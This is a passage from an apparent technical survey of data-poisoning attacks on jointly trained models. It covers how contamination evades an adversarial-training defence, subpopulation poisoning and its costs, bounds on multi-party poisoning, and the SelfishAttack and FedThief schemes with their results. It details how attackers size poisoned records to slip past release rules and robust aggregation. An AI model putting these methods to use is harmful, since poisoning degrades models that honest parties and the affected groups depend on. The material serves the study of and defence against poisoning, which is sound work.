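The first condition, that the party determines the contamination, fails for most of the attacks in the paper. Hayes and Ohrimenko justify it by noting that contaminated data come from a different distribution than the other parties' data. That makes the attacker's data unusual as a whole, but it doesn't show which records are contaminated. If an attacker contaminates half of its records, knowing that a record came from the attacker still leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether it is contaminated. Averaged over ten parties of equal size, *H*(*Z*|*Q*) is 0.1 bits instead of zero. The condition holds exactly only when the attacker contaminates all of its records.

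A small extension of the same argument gives a partial guarantee: if the predictions are independent of the party, they can reveal at most *H*(*Z*|*Q*) bits about the contamination. However, even a tenth of a bit is enough to separate every false record from every genuine one within the attacker's tenth of the pool.

An attacker could get around this by matching the other banks' rejection rate. Suppose ten banks upload 2,000 applications each, and each normally rejects 30%, or 600. The attacker also uploads 600 rejections, but only 300 are genuine. The other 300 are good applicants whom it has relabelled as rejected and recorded as being of the chosen race. If the joint model learns the link between that race and rejection, it rejects about as many of this bank's applicants as of any other's. The second model receives only the outputs, which show nothing unusual about the bank, so training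 does not push the joint model to drop the link. The defence would still limit the attacker to 600 false rejections, or 3% of the pool, because uploading more would make its data stand out.

The published experiments don't include an attacker like this. A NeurIPS (2018) reviewer objected that the evaluation ignored attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. Hayes and Ohrimenko pointed to the guarantees that hold once training converges, but the reviewer noted that convergence depends in practice on the choice of *c*. Another reviewer asked how much contamination the defence could withstand and whether *c* should be tuned for it. A real server could hardly tune *c* this way, because it doesn't know which records are false and so can't measure whether a given value removes the planted link.

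### The cost when parties have different label rates

Making predictions independent of the party means every party's records must receive the same mix of predictions. That is reasonable if the parties have similar customers, but it forces errors if they don't.

Suppose 10% of bank A's applicants and 40% of bank B's should be rejected. A model whose predictions are independent of the party rejects the same share *r* of applicants at both banks. Its error rate is at least the difference between *r* and 10% at bank A, and at least the difference between *r* and 40% at bank B. Whatever *r* is, the two error rates add up to at least 30 points, so at least one bank has an error rate of 15% or more. If both banks have local models that are wrong 12% of the time, at least one of them will get its local model back under the release rule.

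Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general result for any two groups and any training method. If predictions with two possible labels are independent of the group, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their label rates. If the predictions are only roughly independent, that minimum falls by the remaining difference in predictions. In the example, a model that rejects 15% of applicants at bank A and 35% at bank B has a remaining difference of 20 points, so its error rates must add up to at least 10 points.

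Zhao and Gordon also measured the loss of accuracy on the Adult dataset, using its original task of predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women do. They trained the main model both to predict income and to stop an opposing model from guessing a person's sex from the main model's internal features, and they varied the weight of the second aim.

| Weight on hiding sex | Overall error | Gap between men and women in predicted high earners |
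|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

Raising the weight from 0 to 5 removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising it from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap further. These weights are not comparable with Hayes and Ohrimenko's 3, because the models and the hidden quantities differ. Paul and colleagues likewise warn that too strong a constraint can suppress useful information along with the unwanted kind. Some of the loss may be avoidable, since *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) shows that several existing methods fall short of the best available compromise between accuracy and invariance.

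Hayes and Ohrimenko's loss of only 0.6 points is consistent with these results, even though people in different occupations surely differ in education, because their joint model was already wrong on about 29% of records. Two parties with that error rate have a combined error of 58 points, so their label rates could differ by up to 58 points before the minimum required any extra errors. The fresh model still beat chance by 8 points, which gave the joint model some further room. On a task where good models are right 98% of the time, full independence would noticeably increase errors even if the parties' label rates differed only modestly.

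Even when label rates are equal, the server can reduce accuracy by hiding which party a record came from in the model's internal features as well as in its predictions. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with one number per record. One source has values spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½. The other has values spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is right every time. Adding 1 to every value from the first source and subtracting 1 from every value from the second spreads both evenly between 0 and 1, so a value no longer shows which source it came from. But the correct label is now 1 above ½ for the first source and 1 below ½ for the second, so any rule is wrong about exactly one source at every point,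 and its two error rates add up to 100%.

Hayes and Ohrimenko's defence avoids this problem because *g* sees only the predictions. In the example, half the records of each source have the label 1, so the perfect rule already gives both sources the same mix of predictions. Different label rates cause problems under either approach. For internal features, Zhao and colleagues proved a minimum that also grows with the difference in label rates, though it is weaker than Zhao and Gordon's (about 4.6 points for the two banks above instead of 30). In their experiments on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits with different label rates, accuracy on the unlabelled target collection rose during the first few training steps and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the labelled one kept improving.

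Later work tries to correct for this limit. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that combine invariant features with low error on the labelled source "fundamentally flawed" when label rates differ. In *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, Luo and Ren (2024) prove that, under a mild condition, a model's features can't match both overall and within each label if label rates differ. They instead match features within each label and reweight the records to correct for differences in label rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses another option, equal error rates for all groups, which a perfect model could satisfy.

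These remedies were designed for honest data and rely on the labels that a contamination attacker falsifies. Reweighting would treat the malicious bank's extra rejections as a real difference between banks. Matching within each label might help the attacker. An honest model would give low rejection scores to good applicants whom the attacker has labelled as rejected, so these applicants would differ from other banks' rejected applicants. The model could remove that difference by giving the chosen group higher rejection scores, which is what the attacker wants. Requiring equal error rates creates a similar pressure, because an honest model appears to make many errors on the attacker's records.

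### An honest party with a pattern of its own

The theorem does not require *Z* to be false. If *Z* stands for a true pattern that only one party has seen, the same proof shows that the predictions must be independent of it too. The defence removes patterns specific to one party and cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

For example, suppose 1% of payments at nine banks are fraudulent, and 3% at a tenth, which criminals have targeted with a new scheme. If the joint model must flag the same share of payments at every bank, and that share is 1%, it misses at least two thirds of the fraud at the tenth bank, though its accuracy there may fall by only two percentage points. The tenth bank may notice, because its local model catches the scheme, and the release rule may then give it that model. The other nine see no loss until the criminals move on to them. Learning about such unfamiliar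 frauds was the main benefit of pooling in the simulation by Roth and colleagues, and a strict version of this defence could remove much of that benefit.

The joint model might not lose the pattern completely. If the tenth bank had fewer frauds of other kinds, so that its total fraud rate was also 1%, the second model would detect nothing unusual in the predictions and the joint model could keep the pattern. The defence responds to an unusual mix of predictions, which is only loosely connected with dishonesty, so an attacker who keeps the mix normal could also avoid it.

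Hayes and Ohrimenko's test with nine occupations doesn't settle how serious this is, because the 0.6-point loss is an average over all records. They don't break it down by party or look for a pattern that only one party had. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (2021) argues that models restricted to features shared by all sources predict worse than models that also use features specific to one source.

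Brain imaging offers a closer parallel, because hospitals that pool scans want a model to ignore differences between their scanners. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, trained a model to estimate age from scans while pushing a second model towards equal probabilities for all scanners, much like Hayes and Ohrimenko's variant. In a test with many sites, accuracy at identifying the site fell from 55.9% to 6.42%, where chance would give 6.25%. The age estimates improved at every site except one, an honest site whose subjects really were much older than the rest. When sites differ in this way, Dinsdale and colleagues suggest using only matched groups of subjects to remove scanner information. A server for competing companies could try the same, but it would have to match records on details that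 an attacker may have falsified.

As with the trimmed mean, robust aggregation in federated learning can discard contributions from honest parties with rare data. According to *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), this particularly affects minority groups. *FedPCA* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that parties with rare data and parties with wrong labels both have higher losses than ordinary parties. Giving high-loss parties less weight therefore ignores the rare data, while giving them more weight amplifies the wrong labels.

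How much a defence harms honest parties depends heavily on the method. *FUSE* (2026) measures how often several defences reject the fifth of honest updates with the highest loss. Screening updates by their size rejected 22.2–35.7% of these, and up to 91.7% under the worst attack, while catching 61.1–68.6% of the malicious updates. Another method, BOBA, rejected at most 5.6% of these honest updates, but only because it rejected almost nothing. The method that *FUSE* proposes rejected at most 9.7% of them and caught 85.7–99.8% of the malicious ones. A defence can therefore sometimes distinguish unusual honest updates from malicious ones quite well. It has more evidence to use when the attacker falsifies the updates themselves than when the attacker trains normally on a few hundred false records.

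## Damage confined to one group, and what theory says about mostly honest contributors

A defence that looks for unusual parties has little evidence to go on if an attacker falsifies only a few records, all resembling one small group. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues called this a subpopulation attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. The attacker picks a group that occurs naturally in the data, such as customers of a certain age and occupation, and adds records that resemble the group's but have the wrong label. The trained model then makes errors on the group's real members, while its accuracy on everyone else barely changes. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no mark on the inputs.

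### Choosing a group

The attacker can define the group by attributes, such as a combination of education, race and gender in the Adult dataset. This suits an attacker who already knows whom it wants to harm, but it only works if the data includes those attributes.

Alternatively, a clustering algorithm can find the groups. Jagielski and colleagues trained a neural network on data similar to the victims' and compressed the values its last hidden layers computed for each record to ten numbers. They then grouped similar records into 100 clusters. A cluster may have no simple description, though one cluster of face photographs consisted mainly of older white men. Clusters were usually easier to attack than groups defined by attributes, probably because the network already computes similar values for the records in a cluster.

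Once it has a group, the attacker copies the features of typical members and gives all the copies the same wrong label. The poisoning rate is the number of these false records per genuine training record in the group.

The attacker doesn't see the victims' records or the model's parameters. It needs a similar dataset of its own, and it gets the best results if it also knows the model's design. A participant in joint training has both, because it holds its own records and has agreed to the training code.

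### Target damage and collateral damage

Target damage is the attacked model's error rate on the group minus an honestly trained model's error rate on that group. Collateral damage is the same difference for all records outside the group. Unlike contamination accuracy, target damage counts only wrong answers.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 validation records, 50 of them from the target group. Without the attack, the model is wrong about 5 of the 50 and 95 of the other 950, which is 10% of each. After the attack, it is wrong about 25 of the 50 and 114 of the 950. Target damage is 50% − 10%, or 40 points, and collateral damage is 12% − 10%, or 2 points. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 86.1%.

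Collateral damage is only 2 points, but most records are outside the group, so nearly half of the 39 extra errors occur there. To apply the condition for passing the release rule, *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *d* < *G*, substitute target damage for *c* and collateral damage for *d*. If the bank gains 5 points from honest pooling, it still receives this model.

### How much damage the attacks did

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks: predicting income (Adult), gender from face photographs (UTKFace), the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) and the object shown in small images (CIFAR-10). The table gives average results for the five clusters that the attack harmed most on each task, using the largest model tested.

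| Dataset | Genuine records in the group | Target damage at rate 0.5 | At rate 1 | At rate 2 | Collateral damage at rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45 | 19.1 points | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |
| UTKFace | 38 | 24.4 points | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| IMDB | 136 | 3.5 points | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 181 | 29.4 points | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |

On CIFAR-10, about 180 false records in a training set of 25,000 were enough to make the model misclassify most of a cluster. If ten parties had each supplied 2,500 of those records, one attacker could have supplied all the false ones by falsifying about 7% of its share and keeping the rest honest.

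The group makes up only 0.7% of the CIFAR-10 data, so the damage to it lowers overall accuracy by about 0.4 points. The collateral damage lowers accuracy by another 1.3 points. The attack would therefore pass the release rule if victims gained more than about 1.7 points from pooling.

An attack can also leave overall accuracy unchanged. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), flipping 48 labels (0.5% of the training set) caused a vehicle-sound classifier to label 95.7% of trucks as cars. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, and overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

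The table also shows only the most successful of many attacks. When Jagielski and colleagues used a network of a different design from the victims' to find the CIFAR-10 clusters, target damage at rate 1 fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points for the five worst clusters. Groups defined by attributes were also harder to damage, although one attack on the face data cut accuracy for a group of Latino and Middle Eastern people from 100% to 60%.

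Existing defences helped only sometimes. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly trains a model and removes the records that fit it worst. On the face data, it cut target damage from 48 points to about zero for one cluster but raised it from 24 to 26 points for another. TRIM can backfire when false records outnumber genuine ones within the group, because the model then learns the false label and TRIM removes the genuine records as the worst fit. Another defence found every false record in the face data but discarded a quarter of the training set along with them, and target damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points.

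### When no algorithm can tell which labels are true

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning algorithms have no defence against this attack. The proof assumes the data consist of *k* separate groups and each record has one of two labels. The learner knows which group each record belongs to and gives everyone in a group the label most common in that group's training records, ignoring all other groups.

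The attacker takes the smallest group and adds a copy of each of its records with the opposite label. This produces a tie, because the learner has no way to distinguish the genuine records from the false ones, and one more false record decides it. The smallest of *k* groups can't contain more than 1/*k* of the *n* training records, so *n*/*k* false records are enough, and often far fewer are needed. With 1,000 records and five groups, this limit is 200, but if the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 false records are enough with a probability above 99%.

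In a pool of ten parties with 2,000 records each, a group that makes up 1% of every party's data has 180 records from the nine honest parties. An attacker who uploads 181 false records about that group, about 9% of its own data, outnumbers them. The model is then wrong about the whole group but unchanged for everyone else, so each honest party loses at most one percentage point of accuracy.

These assumptions hold only partly for real learners. No group in the experiments fell to 0% accuracy, even with two false records for every genuine one. Real groups also overlap, and false labels affect a model less when it has learned from similar people outside the group.

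The theorem also assumes no outside knowledge. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a carefully annotated validation set could expose an attack. In joint training, each victim already knows that its own records are genuine, so it can test the model on its records from the affected group if it has enough of them. The server also knows who uploaded each record, which the theorem ignores. In the example above, a server that gave each party one vote per group would find nine parties voting one way and one voting the other. But such a vote would also overrule an honest party that alone had seen a true pattern, which is also a problem with adversarial training.

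### Which groups are vulnerable

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how many false records an attacker needs to make a model wrong about at least half of a group. They ran 2,736 attacks on groups of lower earners in the Adult dataset, using linear models, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Neither the size of the group nor the honest model's accuracy on it predicted how difficult the attack was. The result on size complicates the earlier arithmetic, which suggested that an attacker needs the fewest false records against small groups because they have few genuine ones to outweigh.

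How well a model could fit all the genuine data while being wrong about the group did predict how hard the group was to attack. If such a model fits almost as well as the honest one, the attacker needs few false records, because little of the other data pulls the decision boundary back. If the group is surrounded by similar records that the model classifies confidently, the attacker must also outweigh those.

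The number of false records an attack needs is hard to judge from a description of the group. Rose and colleagues compared two groups of women in clerical jobs that were similar in size and that a model trained without false records classified perfectly. The groups differed only in their recorded relationship status, "Unmarried" or "Not In Family". The attack needed false records equal to 2% of the training set (about 310) for the unmarried group and 7% (about 1,100) for the other. If nine honest parties had supplied the genuine data in equal shares, 1,100 false records would make up almost two thirds of what a tenth party of the same size uploads.

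Linear models have little capacity to treat one group differently, and larger models have more. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on Adult, online comments and photographs of celebrities. They flipped the labels of existing records, so a poisoning rate of 2 meant two thirds of a group's labels were false. At that rate, the damage to the targeted group was 89%, 45% and 22% greater in the largest models than in the smallest on the three datasets, respectively.

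The difference between models was greatest for medium-sized groups. For a group of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, target damage was 2 points in the smallest language model and 82 in a larger one. Target damage was high for large groups in every model. For the smallest groups, it averaged only 4 points on the comments and 9 on the photographs.

The finding that small groups resist poisoning doesn't necessarily contradict Rose and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues gave the attacker a budget of false records proportional to the group's size. If the number of false records an attacker needs doesn't depend much on the group's size, as Rose and colleagues found for linear models, a proportional budget will be too small for small groups. In joint training, nothing ties the budget to the group's size. An attacker with 2,000 records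 could use them all against a group of 50, though so many would be easier to notice.

### Protecting minorities and removing poison

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that training methods designed to help minorities, which a victim might use to protect them, can strengthen the attack. These methods often lack information about who belongs to a minority, so they give extra weight to the records that a preliminary model gets wrong. In a set of bird photographs, one method selected 94.6% of the genuine records from the rarest group for extra weight, along with 98.2% of the false ones. The attack reduced accuracy on the target group by 31.4%, compared with 0.8% when the researchers kept the method from giving the false records extra weight.

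The amplified attack was also easy to notice. Overall accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 90.8% without the extra weight on false records, and many victims' local models would be more accurate than the jointly trained one. The attacker gains from such a method only if it amplifies the attacker's records moderately.

Defences that delete suspicious records have the opposite problem, because they can also delete genuine records from minority groups. On photographs of celebrities, one defence stopped a backdoor attack almost completely, but accuracy on the worst-served group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers prevented the defence from deleting genuine minority records. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so the release rule would not detect the difference.

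Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, false records made from the group that the model fits best will probably fit worse than genuine records from any group. A method that tries to help minorities by amplifying badly fitting records would then amplify the false ones first. By the same reasoning, a defence that deletes the worst-fitting records should delete the false ones first. In the experiments, though, the defence deleted false records and genuine records from the rarest group at similar rates.

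In federated learning, an attacker can target a group of users by falsifying the updates it sends. In *Spattack*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attacked a film recommender by controlling 0.1% of its roughly 6,000 users. The attackers' chosen films appeared in the top five recommendations for every user in the target group but only 3.8% of the others, with no loss in recommendation quality. Combining updates by their median stopped this attack, but it made recommendations noticeably worse and failed once attackers made up 1% or more of the users. One attacker among ten companies would be 10% of the parties, although that setting differs in many other ways.

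### A guarantee for attackers in any joint training

All these results concern particular models and data. In *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018) asked what an attacker can achieve against any joint training procedure, whatever its defences. They proved a stronger version of their result in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (ICML 2019).

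Suppose the attacker controls *k* of *m* parties and alters a share *p* of their data. (Formally, the distribution of each record it sends may differ from the honest one by at most *p* in total variation distance.) The attacker picks any bad outcome that the finished model either has or doesn't have. Let *u* be the probability of that outcome when everyone is honest, given the chance involved in which records the parties happen to collect. For some choice of *k* parties, the attacker can raise the probability from *u* to about

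*u*^(1 − *pk*/*m*).

The bad outcome might be an error on one particular applicant. It could also be a model that rejects most applicants from some group but still beats every victim's local model, so the theorem covers attackers who have to pass the release rule.

The attack needs no false labels, because every record the attacker sends is one that an honest party could have sent. When a corrupted party is due to send a record, the attacker draws one from that party's honest distribution and simulates the rest of the training. If the simulated model has the bad outcome, the attacker sends the record. Otherwise, it draws another and repeats the test.

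The exponent comes from comparing partial control with full control. An attacker who chose every record this way would make the bad outcome certain, so each sequence of records that leads to it would become 1/*u* times as likely as before. An attacker who controls only a share *q* = *pk*/*m* of the records multiplies these likelihoods by a geometric average of (1/*u*)^*q*. Multiplying *u* by this factor gives *u*^(1 − *q*).

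| Corrupted parties | Share of their data altered | Exponent | A 1% chance becomes | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Half | 0.95 | 1.3% | 21.7% |
| 1 of 10 | All | 0.90 | 1.6% | 23.5% |
| 1 of 3 | All | 0.67 | 4.6% | 34.2% |
| 5 of 10 | All | 0.50 | 10% | 44.7% |

If one party in ten stays half honest, the guarantee is only that it can raise a 1% risk to about 1.3%. The guarantee is this small because it must hold for every task, including those where one party has very little influence. Suppose a bad outcome occurs only if all ten parties draw an unlucky sample, and each has a 63% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten do is 1%. An attacker who controls one party can make that party's sample unlucky, but the other nine must still draw unlucky samples too, which happens 1.6% of the time. This matches the figure in the table, so no theorem covering every task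 could guarantee a larger increase.

The guarantee also applies only to outcomes that honest training could produce by chance. If honest training would produce a failure once in a billion runs, the theorem guarantees that one half-honest party in ten can raise that to about three in a billion. Large target damage to a group is probably this unlikely in honest training, yet about 180 false labels produced it on CIFAR-10. Attacks on a particular learner can do far more than the theorem guarantees, especially with false labels.

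The 2018 version guarantees an increase in average error of roughly *q*/2 times the variance of the model's error rate between honest training runs. If one party in ten is half-honest and the error rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the guaranteed increase is only about 0.001 percentage points.

The theorem also assumes a well-informed attacker, who can draw samples from every party's distribution and observe the effect of everything the parties have shared so far. In federated learning, the current joint model is enough to observe that effect, so encrypting the individual updates would not prevent the attack. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* defends the access to samples as a cautious assumption, since an attacker may learn about the other parties' data over time. The proof averages over all possible sets of *k* parties, so it shows that at least one set has the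 stated power, but a particular small bank may have less.

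## Rivals who weaken others' models and keep a better one

An attacker who makes the joint model worse normally makes its own copy worse too. When the damage affects only one group, the attacker loses little, because it knows which predictions to ignore. A company that wants a generally better model than its rivals has a harder task, because it must weaken their models while still learning from their data.

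### Sending each rival a different model

In federated learning without a central server, the parties send their parameters directly to one another, and each party combines what it receives into its own copy of the joint model. If everyone is honest and uses the same aggregation rule, all the copies are identical after each round. But a party can send different parameters to different recipients. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and Gong, NeurIPS 2025) describes SelfishAttack, an attack that exploits this. Several colluding parties send their true parameters to one another and false ones to the victims, who send true parameters to everyone.

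The attackers have two goals. The utility goal is for their final models to be more accurate than the model they could get by training only with one another. The competitive-advantage goal is for their models to also be more accurate than the victims'. In the 2023 version of the paper, Jia, Fang and Gong give the example of colluding banks that want to detect fraud better than the other banks in the group, since a better model could bring in more customers.

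These goals conflict. The attackers benefit from joining only through the parameters that the victims send them, and those parameters are useful only while the victims' models are good. If the attackers ruin the victims' models in one round, they receive ruined parameters in the next. They can ignore what the victims send, but then they are only training with one another and miss the utility goal. The attackers therefore need the victims' models to keep learning.

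### The trade-off for a single parameter

In each round, and for each victim separately, the attackers choose what to send so as to minimise

‖*w* − *a*‖² − *λ*‖*w* − *b*‖².

*a* is the model the victim has just trained on its own data, *w* is the model it holds after combining *a* with everything it receives, and *b* is the model it would hold if it combined only the victims' parameters. The double bars denote the distance between two models. The first term keeps *w* close to *a*, so that the victim has something useful to send in the next round. The second term rewards the attackers for moving *w* away from *b*, and *λ* sets the weight of this term.

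A squared distance is a sum over parameters, so the attackers can solve the problem for one parameter at a time. Suppose a victim's own training sets a parameter to 1.0, and combining with the other victims would change it to 1.2. If *λ* is 0, the attackers want the parameter to stay at 1.0. If *λ* is between 0 and 1, the value they want is

*a* + (*a* − *b*) × *λ*/(1 − *λ*),

which is beyond the victim's own value, on the side away from the other victims. A *λ* of 0.5 gives 0.8 and a *λ* of 0.75 gives 0.4. Once *λ* reaches 1, there is no such best value, and the attackers push the parameter to the edge of the range they can reach.

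When *λ* is 0, nothing in the formula rewards damage, but the victim still ends every round with exactly the model it had before combining. It learns nothing from anyone else, so it is in effect training alone without knowing it. Jia and colleagues used this setting against the mean.

The aggregation rule determines how far the attackers can move the aggregated value. They could move a mean anywhere, but Jia and colleagues keep it between the victims' lowest and highest values to make the attack harder to detect. Robust rules narrow the range but still let the attackers shift the result. With 14 victims and six attackers, the attackers can move the median up to the midpoint between the victims' fourth- and fifth-highest values, or down to the midpoint between their fourth- and fifth-lowest. They can move the trimmed mean anywhere between the average of the victims' eight lowest values and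 the average of their eight highest.

The attackers also behave honestly until their own training error has almost stopped falling, so that the victims' models are worth learning from. In the main experiments, they waited until the improvement over the last 50 rounds was less than a tenth of the largest over any 50 rounds. Timing matters most against the mean. When Jia and colleagues shortened the window to 30 rounds or fewer, the attackers started sooner and their lead over the victims almost disappeared.

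### What the victims lost

The main experiments had 20 parties, six of them attackers. The paper assumes that attackers make up less than a third of the parties, so one attacker needs at least three victims. Jia and colleagues tested three aggregation rules on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), FEMNIST (handwritten digits and letters) and Sent140 (tweets that express positive or negative feelings). The table gives the victims' average accuracy. The coalition column shows the coalition baseline, in which the 14 victims trained without the attackers and always used the mean as their aggregation rule.

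| Dataset | Aggregation rule | Alone | Coalition without attackers | Under attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mean | 30.7% | 57.8% | 32.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 30.7% | 57.8% | 42.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 30.7% | 57.8% | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| FEMNIST | Mean | 54.5% | 78.4% | 57.5% | 79.0% |
| FEMNIST | Median | 54.5% | 78.4% | 64.3% | 79.1% |
| FEMNIST | Trimmed mean | 54.5% | 78.4% | 74.7% | 79.5% |
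| Sent140 | Mean | 63.7% | 79.1% | 64.7% | 79.1% |
| Sent140 | Median | 63.7% | 79.1% | 68.3% | 82.4% |
| Sent140 | Trimmed mean | 63.7% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 78.8% |

In all nine settings, the average victim did better under attack than it would have done alone, so it would have accepted the attacked model. But it always did worse than it would have done without the attackers, by from 3.7 points (FEMNIST with the trimmed mean) to 25.2 points (CIFAR-10 with the mean).

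The attack did the most damage against the mean, where victims ended only 1.0 to 3.0 points above their local models, as one would expect if the attack left each of them training alone. Because this margin is small and the table shows only averages, some of the 14 victims may well have ended below their local models. A victim could also have caught this version of the attack easily by comparing its model before and after combining and finding no difference. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the attackers used a *λ* of 0.5 and 1, which would not leave such an obvious trace.

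Whether victims would accept these models also depends on which records they use to test them. Jia and colleagues tested every model on the same general test set, but for CIFAR-10 they split the training images so that about 70% of each party's images came from a single class. A model that always named that class would be right about 70% of the time on the party's own records, but only 10% of the time on the general test set. If victims tested the models on their own records, as the release rule prescribes, a local model could be hard to beat, and some victims might have rejected the joint model even without an attack.

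More elaborate aggregation rules did not stop the attack. Jia and colleagues tested five on CIFAR-10, including Krum, which adopts the single set of parameters closest to its neighbours, and FLTrust, which gives less weight to parameters that differ from the party's own. The victims' accuracy was between 33.3% and 46.9%, again higher than that of their local models and below the coalition baseline.

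The attack as described requires the attackers to see the victims' parameters before sending their own, which may be unrealistic. When the attackers instead used the previous round's parameters as an estimate, their lead over the victims shrank by at most 0.2 points. The attack also worked when only half of the parties took part in each round.

### What the attackers gained

The next table gives the attackers' average accuracy in the same experiments. Their coalition consists of the six attackers training without the victims.

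| Dataset | Aggregation rule | Attackers' coalition | With the attack | No attack | Lead over victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mean | 50.5% | 47.5% | 62.7% | 15.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 50.5% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 50.5% | 59.7% | 64.4% | 11.3 |
| FEMNIST | Mean | 75.5% | 69.7% | 79.0% | 12.3 |
| FEMNIST | Median | 75.5% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 12.8 |
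| FEMNIST | Trimmed mean | 75.5% | 79.2% | 79.5% | 4.5 |
| Sent140 | Mean | 75.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 15.2 |
| Sent140 | Median | 75.1% | 80.4% | 82.4% | 12.1 |
| Sent140 | Trimmed mean | 75.1% | 81.6% | 78.8% | 8.5 |

The attackers' models were always more accurate than the victims', but the attackers missed their utility goal on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST when the parties combined models by taking the mean. In those two settings, they would have had more accurate models if they had trained only with one another. Jia and colleagues explain that the attack weakened the victims' models too much, and the attackers kept averaging those weak models into their own.

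But leaving the group would not have given the attackers a lead. On all three datasets, the coalition of 14 victims was more accurate than the coalition of six attackers, by 2.9 to 7.3 points. The attackers had less data than the victims and could get ahead only by weakening the victims' models.

In seven of the nine settings, the attackers' own model was also less accurate than it would have been if everyone had been honest, by 0.3 to 15.2 points. Jia and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because the attackers' lead over the victims is always larger. That is true of their results except on CIFAR-10 with the mean, where the attackers lost 15.2 points for a lead of 15.0. Such a trade makes sense only for a company that cares more about being ahead of its rivals than about the quality of its own model.

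Cruder attacks helped the attackers less. In one test on CIFAR-10, the victims combined parameters with the trimmed mean and the attackers with the ordinary mean. With SelfishAttack, the attackers reached 59.7% accuracy when they combined everyone's parameters and 54.0% when they combined only their own, so including the victims' parameters added 5.7 points. An older attack, which tries to push the victims' models as far off course as possible, reduced the victims' accuracy to 44.0%, compared with 48.4% under SelfishAttack. But the attackers who used it reached only 45.6% when they included the victims' parameters, and 54.0% when they left them out.

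Too large a *λ* causes the same problem. Against the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10, raising *λ* from 0.5 to 1 increased the lead from 6.2 to 11.3 points. Raising it further reduced the lead, because the victims' damaged models began to harm the attackers.

Jia and colleagues suggest two defences, which they did not test. The parties could use cryptography to ensure that each sends the same parameters to everyone. This should weaken the attack, though the attackers could still send one false model to all the victims. Or each party could train inside a trusted execution environment, which would prove to the others that its parameters came from the agreed training code. An attacker could then cheat only by falsifying its training data.

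### Repairing the joint model in private

A central server sends everyone the same joint model, so an attacker can't give its rivals a worse copy than its own. To end up with a better model, it has to repair its damaged copy in private. *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye, 2025) proposes a way for colluding attackers to do this.

Each attacker keeps three models. The first follows the joint model from round to round, and the attacker uses it to produce the false updates it sends to the server. The second, a private model, learns from the attackers' own data, and they share its true updates only with one another. The third, an error model, learns only from the false updates, so it shows the damage those updates do.

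After each round, each attacker runs all three models on a fifth of its own records that it kept out of training. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple formula that weighs the three models' scores to predict the correct labels. The attackers average their formulas, and each trains its private model to match both the true labels and the combined predictions. The private model thus picks up what the honest parties contributed to the joint model. Because the attackers know what they sent, they can also partly correct for the damage.

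Zhang and Ye simulated 50 parties with similar data, of which 10 or 20 were attackers. They combined FedThief with three existing model-poisoning attacks and tested it against six ways of combining updates. On CIFAR-10, with 10 attackers, the attackers' model ranged from 0.03 points less accurate than the joint model to 4.3 points more accurate. With 20 attackers, it was 1.3 to 35.4 points more accurate. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that nearly any model can learn, the model from 10 attackers was never more than 0.3 points more accurate than the joint model and was sometimes less accurate.

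The attackers' lead was largest mainly because the joint model had collapsed to 16.2% accuracy, when guessing would give 10%. Their own model reached 51.6%, less than the 59.4% everyone would have had with the same aggregation rule and no attack. In every CIFAR-10 experiment, the attackers' model was less accurate than a joint model trained without an attack.

The attackers gained from taking part. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, the private model alone reached 49.3% accuracy with 10 attackers and 50.2% with 20, which is roughly what the attackers could achieve without the others. Combining all three models raised accuracy to 57.6% and 56.0%.

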